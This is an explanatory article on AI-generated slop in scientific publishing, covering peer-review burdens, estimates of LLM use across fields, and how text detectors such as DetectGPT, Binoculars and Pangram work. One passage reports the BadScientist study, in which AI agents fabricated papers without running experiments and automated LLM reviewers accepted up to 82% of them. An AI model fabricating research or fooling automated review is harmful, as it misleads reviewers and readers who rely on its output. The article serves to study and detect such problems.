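# Detecting AI-generated slop in scientific publishing

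## What is AI slop in scientific publishing?

AI slop is AI-generated content that looks finished but lacks substance and is easy to produce in volume. Scientific journals, conferences and preprint servers now receive research papers of this kind. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that assesses how a paper's sections, claims, citations and figures relate to each other. Most earlier tools are text detectors, which estimate from wording alone whether a passage came from a large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI system trained to predict text, and it can write, edit or translate prose.

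Editors want help because good writing is no longer a reliable sign of good research. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania and edits a bioethics journal, said that AI gives articles a "sheen" that makes them sound better while "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

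### How a paper gets published, and whose time a bad one costs

A researcher submits a manuscript through a journal's website. An editor, usually a working academic with other duties, reads enough of it to decide whether it deserves a full review. If it doesn't, the editor rejects it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. If it does, the editor invites a few specialists in the subject, most of them unpaid, to review it. The reviewers read the paper closely, write reports on its methods and claims, and recommend that the editor accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Papers that aren't rejected usually go back to their authors for revision, and often the same reviewers read the new version. Big computer science conferences work in much the same way, except that thousands of papers can arrive for one deadline and the organisers must find reviewers for all of them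 at once.

Preprint servers such as arXiv and bioRxiv post papers before peer review. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and resembles research, but they don't referee it. A bad preprint therefore takes a little of a moderator's time and more of its readers' time, since nobody has checked the work for them. Even this light check is under strain. Gault (2026) reported in the technology publication 404 Media that arXiv submissions have doubled in two years and that arXiv has begun to limit them.

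At every stage, slop makes work for someone other than the author. Oh and colleagues include this in their account of slop, which they say moves the burden of verification onto the recipient. That burden always existed, but writing a plausible paper used to take weeks, which limited how many were written. An author with an LLM can skip most of that effort, but the reviewer still has to check the paper.

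Stopping a bad paper takes the least work at the editor's desk, before it goes to reviewers, so this is the obvious stage to use a detector. Mistakes at this stage are serious, because a rejected author gets no reviewer's report and may never learn what went wrong. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a slower method that Nihar Shah tried over two weeks in August 2026. Shah is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the editors-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. He picked ten papers that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk first. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third made an appointment but didn't turn up. For the remaining seven papers, Shah spoke to authors ranging from undergraduates to university teachers. For three of those papers, they could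 not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for or which part of the paper supported a claim in its abstract.

The journal rejected all ten papers anyway. Shah chose them informally from those already marked for rejection, so the trial can't be used to estimate how many authors don't know their own papers. It does give some idea of how much work checking takes. Ten papers that the journal could have rejected with a form letter required seven conversations, plus the reading and correspondence.

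Some of these papers reach peer review. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes receiving three review requests from reputable journals within two months, each for a manuscript that Munger judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but the authors had either disclosed none or, in Munger's view, understated it. Munger wrote to the editors each time, and they replied that a critical review could mention the concern but that they would take no action themselves. The evidence of AI writing in these cases is one experienced reader's judgment, which may well be sound but which an editor would find hard to cite in a rejection letter.

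### Four kinds of paper that people call AI-written

If a chemist writes up an experiment in a second language and asks an LLM to correct the English, the resulting paper is AI-assisted, but few people would call it slop, because the research and the argument are the chemist's own. A text detector may still give the paper a high score, because it analyzes only the wording. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) sets out two ways to classify lightly edited text, either as a stand-in for AI writing or as human writing with assistance. Anyone testing a detector has to choose one, and that choice determines whether a flag on the chemist's paper counts as a success or a false accusation. Error rates from tests that use different classifications are therefore not comparable.

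Suppose instead that the chemist gives the LLM a table of results and some notes and asks for a manuscript. The chemist still did the research, but the LLM wrote the sentences, so the text is AI-generated. The paper's quality now depends heavily on what the chemist does with the draft. An LLM will readily supply a motivation, a discussion and citations that nobody has thought about, and an author in a hurry may leave them in.

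A careful author can rely on AI more heavily than this and still produce something that reviewers want. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes using AI agents, LLM-driven programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to automate parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training method. The researchers checked the work thoroughly, edited the manuscript and sent it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a main conference talk after outside peer review. They stress that they did not submit the system's unaltered output and that they remain responsible for the paper's methods and claims. This is a single paper, from people with an interest in showing their system at its best, but a rule against any paper with substantial AI involvement would have excluded it.

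Other systems are designed to work without a person. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes software that connects the idea, code, experiment, analysis and manuscript in one workflow. The best-known example, Sakana's The AI Scientist, also puts its papers through a simulated peer review. FARS starts from a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Papers produced this way can rest on real experiments, at least where the experiments only require running code, but they don't have to. In BadScientist, a study cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, agents fabricated papers without running any experiments, and the LLM review systems tested accepted up to 82% of them. That figure is the worst case and applies to automated reviewers, not human ones, but it is still a reason to be wary of handing peer review to LLMs.

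A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated or low-quality papers, or authorship of them. Mills existed long before LLMs, and their papers can come from a ghostwriter, a template or a chatbot. They are defined by the sale. The people named as authors did not do the work, and often nobody did. Lacsina reports in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* that a screening tool has flagged about 250,000 cancer studies showing signs of paper mill involvement. These signs are grounds for suspicion, but they do not prove that all the flagged studies are fraudulent.

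Paper mills and end-to-end systems are getting harder to tell apart. Median Watch's *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* argues that agents make possible "fast-churn research" that doesn't start from a human's question. Someone who wants a long publication list may soon be able to use agents instead of paying a mill.

### Origin and quality

Vitomir Kovanovic of the University of South Australia describes AI slop as low-quality AI output made with minimal or no human effort. This typical definition covers both origin and quality, and a paper must meet both criteria to count as slop. The conference paper on neural networks was produced with a lot of AI but satisfied its reviewers, while a muddled paper that a professor wrote unaided would not meet the criterion for origin. Much of the confusion about slop comes from using evidence of who wrote a paper to judge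 its quality, or the reverse, partly because the word covers both.

The narrower term *scientific slop* comes from Oh and colleagues, who define it as recurring breakdowns in how scientific reasoning connects across a paper. Each part looks plausible when read alone, but the introduction might make a claim that nothing leads up to, or a later section might repeat the introduction instead of developing the argument. The definition doesn't mention AI, and the paper reports that reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, already mark down human authors for the same faults. Yet the team tests its measures on a benchmark that labels each paper by whether AI or a human produced it, rather than by whether its reasoning has these faults. AI origin and these faults may go together very often, but that needs to be shown with evidence.

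Editors' impressions also mix the question of whether AI wrote a paper with the question of whether the paper is good. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, helped evaluate about 500 submissions to the journal *Accountability in Research* in 2025. In Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026), he says that a fraction of them seemed obviously AI-generated, and that editors have "a good nose" for such papers because they can be very incoherent. But an editor who identifies AI papers by their incoherence will send the ones with the sheen Wexler describes on to review, and will come away thinking that AI papers are incoherent.

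### Fake papers before chatbots

Computer-generated papers were a problem well before LLMs. In 2005, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that builds computer-science papers by filling sentence templates with randomly chosen jargon. The papers have abstracts, graphs and references but are meaningless. The students wanted to expose venues that would accept anything, and some accepted SCIgen papers. *How computer-generated fake papers are flooding academia* (2014), a news article reposted by Engineering Evil, reported that conferences were accepting such papers.

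More careful cheats copied a published paper and ran it through paraphrasing software so that a plagiarism checker would find no matching passages. The software replaced words with synonyms, even in technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness" and "breast cancer" became "bosom peril". Researchers named these *tortured phrases*. They are strong evidence of paraphrasing software because no specialist would write them.

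The Problematic Paper Screener is a tool that searches the scientific literature for such traces. Its developers published their counts in The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener*, no later than February 2025. They had found more than 280 papers written entirely by SCIgen, some still in circulation, and nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each, so disguised copying was evidently much more common than pure nonsense. They had also identified more than 764,000 articles that cite retracted work, about 5,000 of which had five or more retracted papers in their reference lists.

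LLMs have largely defeated the older method of searching for absurd phrases. An associate editor of a scientific journal, writing in Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, reports handling more than 20 manuscripts in recent months that turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their structure, methods and even tables closely followed the originals, but their measured text similarity was abnormally low. LLMs disguise copied work by paraphrasing it, as older software did, but they keep standard terms such as "breast cancer" intact. Without absurd phrases to search for, detectors have to rely on probabilities, and interpreting their results requires some vocabulary.

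### What the detection figures mean

A detector gives each paper a score, and a journal flags papers that score above a chosen cut-off, called the *threshold*, such as 80 out of 100. The score can depend on which part of the paper is tested. The detector maker unslop (2026) reports a case in which the abstract alone scored less than 20% and the main text more than 70%.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. If 5 out of 100 human-written papers score above the threshold, the rate is 5%.

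The *true-positive rate* is the share of AI-generated texts that a detector flags. If 60 out of 100 AI-generated papers score above the detector's threshold, the rate is 60%, and the other 40 go undetected.

Raising a detector's threshold flags fewer human-written papers by mistake but misses more AI-generated ones, so its false positive rate and detection rate each mean little without the other. unslop set its threshold at a score exceeded by only 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. At that threshold, the detector catches 85% of AI-generated academic text, by unslop's own figures.

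*Pairwise accuracy* is how often a detector gives the AI paper the more AI-like score in a matched pair, meaning two papers on the same problem, exactly one of which came from an AI. Guessing would get 50%, and Oh and colleagues report about 86% for their detector. The measure needs no threshold, which suits researchers who want to compare methods. But it overstates how well a detector would work for an editor, who receives a single paper and doesn't know whether it came from an AI.

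*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI paper scores higher than a randomly chosen human paper, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike pairwise accuracy, AUROC compares every AI paper with every human paper, whatever their subjects.

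The *base rate* is the share of submissions that are actually AI-generated. If a journal receives 1,000 papers and 100 of them are AI-generated, its base rate is 10%. The base rate depends on the journal, so a detector's vendor can't supply it, but an editor needs it to judge how far to trust a flag. At a journal that received no AI-generated papers, every flagged paper would be human-written, however accurate the detector.

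## How much scientific writing now comes from AI?

An editor can't directly measure a journal's base rate of AI use, because many authors who use AI don't disclose it. Researchers have instead estimated the share across whole collections of papers. Recent estimates range from about 12% to 89%, largely because the studies counted different things in different fields.

### Submissions to arXiv

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 submissions. On 1 October arXiv tightened its limit on how many papers each author may submit,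 but submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At that pace, arXiv would receive as many papers in under six years as the 2,980,812 its *Monthly Submissions* page lists for August 1991 to March 2026.

Accounts differ on how fast computer science grew. Gault reports that submissions "sextupled in the computer science category" in two years. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the new limit, reports growth of more than sixfold for cs.AI alone, the artificial intelligence category within computer science. The sixfold figure almost certainly applies only to cs.AI. Across all subjects, arXiv received 19,794 more papers in September 2026 than in September 2024. If all of computer science had sextupled, it would have grown by five times its 2024 level, so that level could have been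 at most about 3,960 papers, or 19% of arXiv's total, unless other subjects shrank. Computer science was already arXiv's largest field in 2024, with a much bigger share than that.

None of these counts measures how much of the text an LLM wrote; measuring that requires examining the text itself. More people now do research on AI, which would increase submissions to cs.AI even if they all wrote their own papers. Counts can also rise because LLMs speed up coding and data analysis, and because some authors split one study into several papers. However, Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author per month, which growth in the number of researchers can't explain. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit a large number of low-quality papers.

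### Estimating AI use from word counts

PubMed Central is a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. In 2022 about 3% of its full texts contained the word "underscore" or one of its inflections, and in 2025 nearly 30% did, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025). The word doesn't prove that an LLM helped write any particular paper, since some authors always liked it, but LLMs are the obvious explanation for such a large increase. An analyst can therefore estimate how common AI use is across the whole collection without accusing any individual author.

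To find words that signal AI writing, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared how often each word appeared in 2024 abstracts with the frequency predicted from earlier years. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. A more common word such as "potential" can't increase by such a large multiple, but the share of abstracts containing it was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. During the Covid pandemic, the excess words were almost all about subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", whereas in 2024 they were almost all style words. A new research topic, such as a disease, wouldn't explain such a widespread change in style.

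In August 2026, the same group published a better way to estimate LLM use from marker words, in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). They started from 379 marker words, including "these". They fitted a straight line to the monthly share of abstracts containing "these" from 2018 to 2022, then extended it to December 2025. The line predicted 33%, but the actual share was 50%, so an LLM must have put the word into at least 17 of every 100 abstracts.

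Seventeen is too low, because some of the abstracts that went through an LLM would have contained "these" anyway. Let *q* be the share of abstracts that contain the word, *h* the share that would contain it if people had written every abstract unaided, *m* the share among abstracts that an LLM wrote or edited, and *β* the proportion of abstracts that an LLM wrote or edited. Then

*q* = (1 − *β*) × *h* + *β* × *m*

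and solving for *β* gives

*β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

The researchers can measure *q* and project *h*. They can't observe *m*, but it is at most 1, since a word can't appear in more than 100% of abstracts. Setting *m* to 1 gives the lowest possible estimate of the share of abstracts edited by an LLM. For "these", that minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. For example, if an LLM edited 254 of 1,000 abstracts, and "these" appears in all 254 and in 33% of the other 746 (246 abstracts), the total is 500, as observed.

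Counting a single word misses every LLM-edited abstract that doesn't contain it, so the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set of marker words. Two hundred of the rarest marker words together gave a minimum of only 11% for December 2025, lower than "these" alone, because many LLM-edited abstracts contain none of them. If the set includes too many common words, nearly every abstract written without an LLM also contains one, and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers tried 19 cut-offs for how common a word could be, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the one with the highest minimum, which was 68% for abstracts in December 2025. Nearly every abstract contains at least one word from a set this broad, so *m* has to be close to 1 and the minimum has to be close to the true share. The researchers therefore treat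 the 68% as an estimate of the true share.

By the same formula, an estimate of 89% means that papers with none of the marker words are 89% rarer than the old trend predicts, so where it predicts 100 of them, only 11 exist. Someone who never uses an LLM but picks up a marker word from reading other people's papers will therefore count as an LLM user. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the opposite one, that some authors now avoid words associated with AI. They don't know which effect is stronger. But it would take a lot of imitation to overturn the result. If imitation alone had halved the number of papers without marker words, an estimate of 89% would fall only to 78%.

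The team also tested the method on 100,000 simulated texts with a known share of LLM use, and recovered that share to within two percentage points every time. But the simulation assumed the human word rates were known, so it confirms the arithmetic without testing the projection from 2022, which becomes less reliable every year.

### Biomedical papers at the end of 2025

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 papers in PubMed Central. All were in English, dated from 2017 to 2025, and divided into an introduction, methods, results and discussion. For whole papers, they estimated LLM use at 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. Their estimate for December 2025 alone was 89%, with a standard error of three percentage points.

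Longer sections give authors more chances to use an LLM and leave more room for marker words, so comparing whole sections would be misleading. The researchers therefore also tested a random 255-word passage, about the length of an abstract, from each section. In December 2025, 68% of Discussion passages and 32% of Methods passages showed LLM use. For whole Methods sections the figure was 54%, so authors seem to be using LLMs on parts of them. The difference between the sections makes sense because authors have to interpret and persuade in the Discussion, while much of the Methods lists the steps they took. Dmitry Kobak, the senior author, was more concerned about the Results, where 58% of whole sections showed LLM use. In *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, he said that LLMs are prone to inventing data.

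The estimates also vary by country. Among 2025 papers, they were highest for those whose first authors worked in South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%), and lowest for the UK (28%, with a standard error of seven points). The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest of the world. The researchers used the same set of words for every country, so some of these figures may be too low. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if much of the use is translation and polishing. In 2022, 79% of papers from the non-English-speaking group contained at least one word from the set, compared with 92% from the English-speaking group. By 2025, the shares were 95% and 96%.

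### Why the estimate for 2024 rose from 13.5% to 31%

The group's earlier study estimated that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts involved LLM use. The new method puts the figure at 31%. Kobak told the newspaper that the team at first thought it had made a mistake.

The old figure was a frequency gap, the difference between the observed and expected shares of abstracts containing the chosen words. It was reported as an "at least" figure, but readers tended to drop that qualifier. The gap leaves out two groups of LLM-edited abstracts: those that would have contained the chosen words anyway, and those that contain none of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an LLM edited 31% of abstracts, and that the chosen words appear in 40% of unaided abstracts and 84% of edited ones. The gap would be 0.31 × 0.44, or 13.6 percentage points, less than half the true share of 31%. The new method corrects for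 the first group by dividing the gap by the share of abstracts expected to contain none of the chosen words, and it shrinks the second group by using a broader set of words.

The two studies also sampled different papers. The older one used abstracts from PubMed, a larger index that includes many papers without free full text, while the new one used PubMed Central. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference in estimates to the method, and they are probably right about most of it, because other frequency-gap studies of 2024 papers also gave estimates between 12% and 16%. Analyzing whole papers instead of abstracts raises the 2024 estimate from 31% to 52%, since an author who wrote the abstract without AI may have used it elsewhere.

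Other researchers have tried to estimate *m* directly by asking an LLM to write or rewrite abstracts and counting the words in the output. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such studies of computer science abstracts on arXiv from early 2024. Their results were 35% and 18%, which differ because the result depends on which LLM the researchers use and how they prompt it. The new method does not require choosing an LLM or a prompt. Its result also roughly agrees with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents reported using LLMs for help with writing.

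### Philosophy

Noichl (2026), in the post *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a text detector over philosophy papers from 2021 onwards. The papers came from two well-regarded, free-to-read journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* (196 papers) and *Ergo* (372), and two archives where philosophers upload their work, the PhilSci-Archive (4,723) and PhilPapers' PhilArchive (29,954). Noichl left out papers shorter than 1,500 words because detectors do badly on short texts.

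The detector, MELD, is an open-source program that scores text by its likeness to known human and AI writing. Noichl chose it partly because a leading commercial detector would have cost about five dollars per paper. Noichl set the threshold for each of the four sources so that MELD would mistakenly flag 1% of the papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Any rise above 1% in later years is therefore probably due to AI.

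In a sample of about 12,000 published papers, the flagged share rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. The two journals supplied only 568 of these papers, so most of the sample must be archive copies of work published elsewhere. Noichl concludes that AI-generated content is increasingly clogging up the preprint archives. The 2026 data are incomplete because the service that supplied the PhilArchive papers had only about a third of that year's records.

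About one percentage point of the 12% comes from false positives. MELD detects 99.7% of AI texts at this threshold on its developers' own test data, and if it did as well on philosophy, the true share would be close to 11%. Noichl suspects, however, that MELD is weaker on the newest LLMs, in which case the true share is higher. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), which republished the study for the profession, notes that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold. It also describes the 12% as philosophy involving "some AI assistance", which is milder than "AI-generated" in Noichl's title. The milder wording is safer because Noichl was looking for text that an LLM had generated or processed in any way, including polishing.

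### How 89% and 12% can both be right

Suppose a medical researcher writes a 5,000-word paper and asks an LLM to smooth two paragraphs of the Discussion. The LLM adds "these findings underscore". The paper now contains marker words that it might otherwise have lacked, and it adds a little to the 89%. But a text detector scores all 5,000 words, which are mostly human prose, so the paper probably stays below a threshold that only 1% of human papers exceed. Noichl wanted to catch light editing too, but a strict threshold makes that hard because lightly edited prose is still mostly the author's.

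In the biomedical study, Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for December 2025 fell from 89% to 40% when they analyzed only one random 255-word passage per paper. Short passages leave less room for marker words, so 40% may be too low. Even so, a large part of the 89% seems to be papers in which an LLM was used on some passages but not others.

The share also varies by field. unslop scored the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers from ten groups of fields and flagged about a third of the newest ones. That share is nearly three times as high as Noichl's, even though unslop's threshold is stricter. unslop makes the detector it used, so the figure deserves some suspicion, but it suggests that philosophers rely on LLMs less for writing than scientists do.

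*AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a working paper by Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang, who examined the dissertations of nearly all US doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics since 2019. They found no AI writing before 2023 and some in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026. They ran the detection on every abstract and confirmed, using a sample of complete dissertations, that the abstracts were a fair guide to the full text. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami), a study for the research group Epoch AI, counted disclosures instead. Authors acknowledged using AI in 4% of mathematics preprints on arXiv in April 2026 and 25% in August, though some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose it. In 6% of the August preprints, they credited AI with a substantial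 contribution to the research, which has little to do with whether AI wrote the text.

| Count | Papers | Share | What puts a paper or passage in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Whole biomedical papers, December 2025 | 89% | Any LLM use, estimated from marker words |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Random 255-word passages from those papers | 40% | The same, within the passage |
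| unslop | New arXiv papers, up to July 2026 | About a third | Full text scores above a 0.4% false-positive threshold |
| Weinberg | US science and engineering dissertations, 2026 | 29% | AI writing detected |
| Abrishami | arXiv mathematics preprints, August 2026 | 25% | Authors acknowledge AI use |
| Noichl | Published philosophy, 2026 | About 12% | Text scores above a 1% false-positive threshold |

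Running the word-frequency method on Noichl's papers, or MELD on the biomedical ones, would show how much of the gap comes from the field and how much from the method. The unit of counting alone can also change the estimate substantially, from 89% to 40% within one set of papers.

An editor can't directly use any of these numbers as a base rate for submissions. The biomedical papers and most of Noichl's sample had already passed peer review, while submissions also include papers that reviewers will reject. The editor would also have to decide what counts as AI-written. If one AI-polished paragraph is enough, nearly every submission to a biomedical journal qualifies, and flagging them would be pointless.

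### How many of these papers are bad?

Neither the 89% nor the 12% measures quality. A careful trial report that an LLM translated from Korean raises the biomedical figure as much as a fabricated one does. Andrew Gray of University College London, who has made estimates of this kind, told the newspaper that current detection tools can't separate papers that an LLM wrote outright from papers that it only polished. Both carry similar traces, so journals struggle to use them to screen out poor papers.

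One way to count bad papers is to look for fabricated references, since an author can't have read a source that doesn't exist. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, quotes a study in *The Lancet* whose researchers checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers and found fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

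The share of papers with fabricated references has risen about tenfold in three years but is still under 0.4%. An LLM can also write a worthless paper whose references are all real, so the share of bad papers must be higher, perhaps much higher.

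## How do detectors tell AI-written text from human text?

Counting marker words can show that LLMs helped write many of a journal's papers, but not which ones. Text detectors score one text at a time. Some use an LLM's probabilities to measure how predictable the wording is. Others are classifiers, programs trained on many labelled examples to distinguish AI text from human text. MELD, which Noichl ran on philosophy papers, and its commercial rival Pangram are both classifiers. The probability methods became prominent earlier and are easier to understand.

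### How predictable is the wording?

An LLM handles text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection, the text so far is "President", and the candidates for the next token include "Joe" (probability 0.37), "Biden" (0.24) and "Donald" (0.11).

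The same calculation works on a finished passage by an unknown author. A detector runs the passage through an LLM and records the probability of each token that actually appears, given the tokens before it. *Perplexity* condenses these probabilities into one number. For a passage of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L,

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L) / *L*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the LLM had faced four equally likely tokens at each step. If the third token is a rarer choice, with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20.

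LLMs choose likely tokens more often than people do, so their text tends to have lower perplexity. The simplest detector flags any passage whose perplexity falls below a threshold, and it works moderately well. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee et al., 2023) reports an average AUROC of 0.83 for this method on news articles by five early LLMs. The first version of the commercial detector GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the perplexity varies along the text. Epoch AI, which tested several detectors in 2026, still describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity.

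### Comparing a passage with rewrites of itself

Mitchell and colleagues noticed that almost any small rewording of an LLM's text makes it less probable under that LLM, because the text already consists mostly of tokens to which the LLM assigns high probability. Rewording a person's text may make it more or less probable.

Their method, DetectGPT, turns this into a test. A second language model, T5, blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps with its own suggestions. It does this up to 100 times. The LLM under suspicion then scores the original and all the rewrites, and DetectGPT calculates

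*d* = log *p*(original) − average log *p*(rewrites).

Suppose the original has a log probability of −200 and the rewrites average −215. Then *d* is 15, which suggests that an LLM wrote the passage. If a different passage scores −260 and its rewrites average −261, *d* is only 1, and a person probably wrote it. DetectGPT also divides *d* by a measure of how much the rewrites' scores vary, so that the same threshold can work for different passages. On fake news articles from the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, the method reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type.

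DetectGPT works best when the LLM that scores a passage also wrote it. But an editor doesn't know which LLM an author used, and companies often keep their models' full probabilities private. *Glimpse* tries to work around the second problem by estimating the hidden probabilities. DetectGPT also takes a lot of computation, since it needs up to 100 rewrites of every passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) skips the rewriting and compares each token with the alternatives at that point in the text.

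### Allowing for an unusual subject

Perplexity also depends on the topic the author chose. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector doesn't have the prompt, and without it the words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are very unlikely to appear together. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human writing, so a simple perplexity test would have classified it as human.

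Their detector, Binoculars, compares the passage's perplexity with the perplexity that an LLM's own choices would have had in the same place:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity.

The numerator is the log-perplexity already defined, calculated with one LLM. The denominator is the log-perplexity to expect from that LLM if a second, closely related LLM had picked every token. At each position, Binoculars multiplies the second LLM's probability for each possible token by the first LLM's negative log probability for that token, and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the passage.

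Take a passage that has reached "the capybara studied", and pretend that only three tokens could come next.

| Next token | Second LLM's probability | First LLM's probability | Negative log of the first LLM's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| distant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The denominator is 0.5 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 1.055. If the author wrote "black", the score is 0.916 / 1.055, or 0.87. If the author wrote "distant", it is 1.609 / 1.055, or 1.53. Binoculars attributes text to an LLM when the score is below 0.901, so it would classify "black" as machine text and "distant" as human text. An odd subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio changes little. The capybara passage scored 0.73, and Binoculars correctly classified it as machine text.

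Binoculars detected over 90% of the news, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without any training on ChatGPT's output. But it also gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, which wrongly classified it as AI-written. LLMs have processed the Constitution so often that they can predict nearly every word of it, and Binoculars can't distinguish text that an LLM has memorised from text that an LLM wrote. It made the same mistake with three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried.

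Binoculars works much less well on text from newer chat models. In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested it on text from four recent models, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 0.6% of the AI texts, less than the 1% that random flagging would have caught. *Fast-DetectGPT* caught 17%. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing detector, but the drop in Binoculars' performance is too large for that to explain much of it. The drop is probably because Binoculars gets its probabilities from two Falcon models released in 2023, and the word choices in recent chat models' text no longer resemble Falcon's.

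### Teaching a classifier with paired texts

A classifier is a neural network that assigns a text a score. During training, software adjusts the network's internal numbers until texts labelled AI score high and texts labelled human score low. Nobody has to specify how the two differ. Pangram, which makes the detector of the same name, describes the task as author identification, with each LLM as an author whose habits are hard to suppress.

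Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram in 2023. Its partners include Substack and PubShield, a platform that scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked with Pangram in 2026 to screen submissions to its position paper track.

A classifier will exploit any difference between the human and AI texts it is trained on, including irrelevant ones. If the human texts are mostly physics papers and the AI texts are mostly product reviews, it can get a perfect score by learning to recognise physics. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, avoid this by pairing each human text with a similar AI text, which they call a synthetic mirror. For a student essay, they ask an LLM to suggest a title, then to write an essay with that title and of about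 the same length. Sometimes they also supply the original's opening sentences so that the LLM continues in the same style. They delete phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay" so that the classifier doesn't learn to look for them.

More data alone didn't solve the problem. Emi and Spero had about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, 3 million of them scientific papers, but accuracy levelled off after about 40,000 examples for each type of writing and never passed 98%. Most texts were too easy to teach the network anything more. So they went looking for its mistakes:

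1. They train a first version on a modest set of human texts and their mirrors.
2. They run it on the large pool of human texts and collect those that it wrongly labels as AI. These are the *hard negatives*, "negative" meaning human-written.
3. They generate a mirror for each hard negative and add both texts to the training set.
4. They retrain, and repeat the process until the new version is no better than the last.

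Without the mirrors in step 3, the network might learn that all stiff, formulaic abstracts are human, because the researchers would be adding only the human ones it had wrongly flagged. When each is paired with an equally stiff AI abstract, the network has to find some other difference. This process cut the false-positive rate from 1.54% to 0.04% on scientific papers that Emi and Spero had kept out of training. These are the company's own figures, from a 2024 version of the product.

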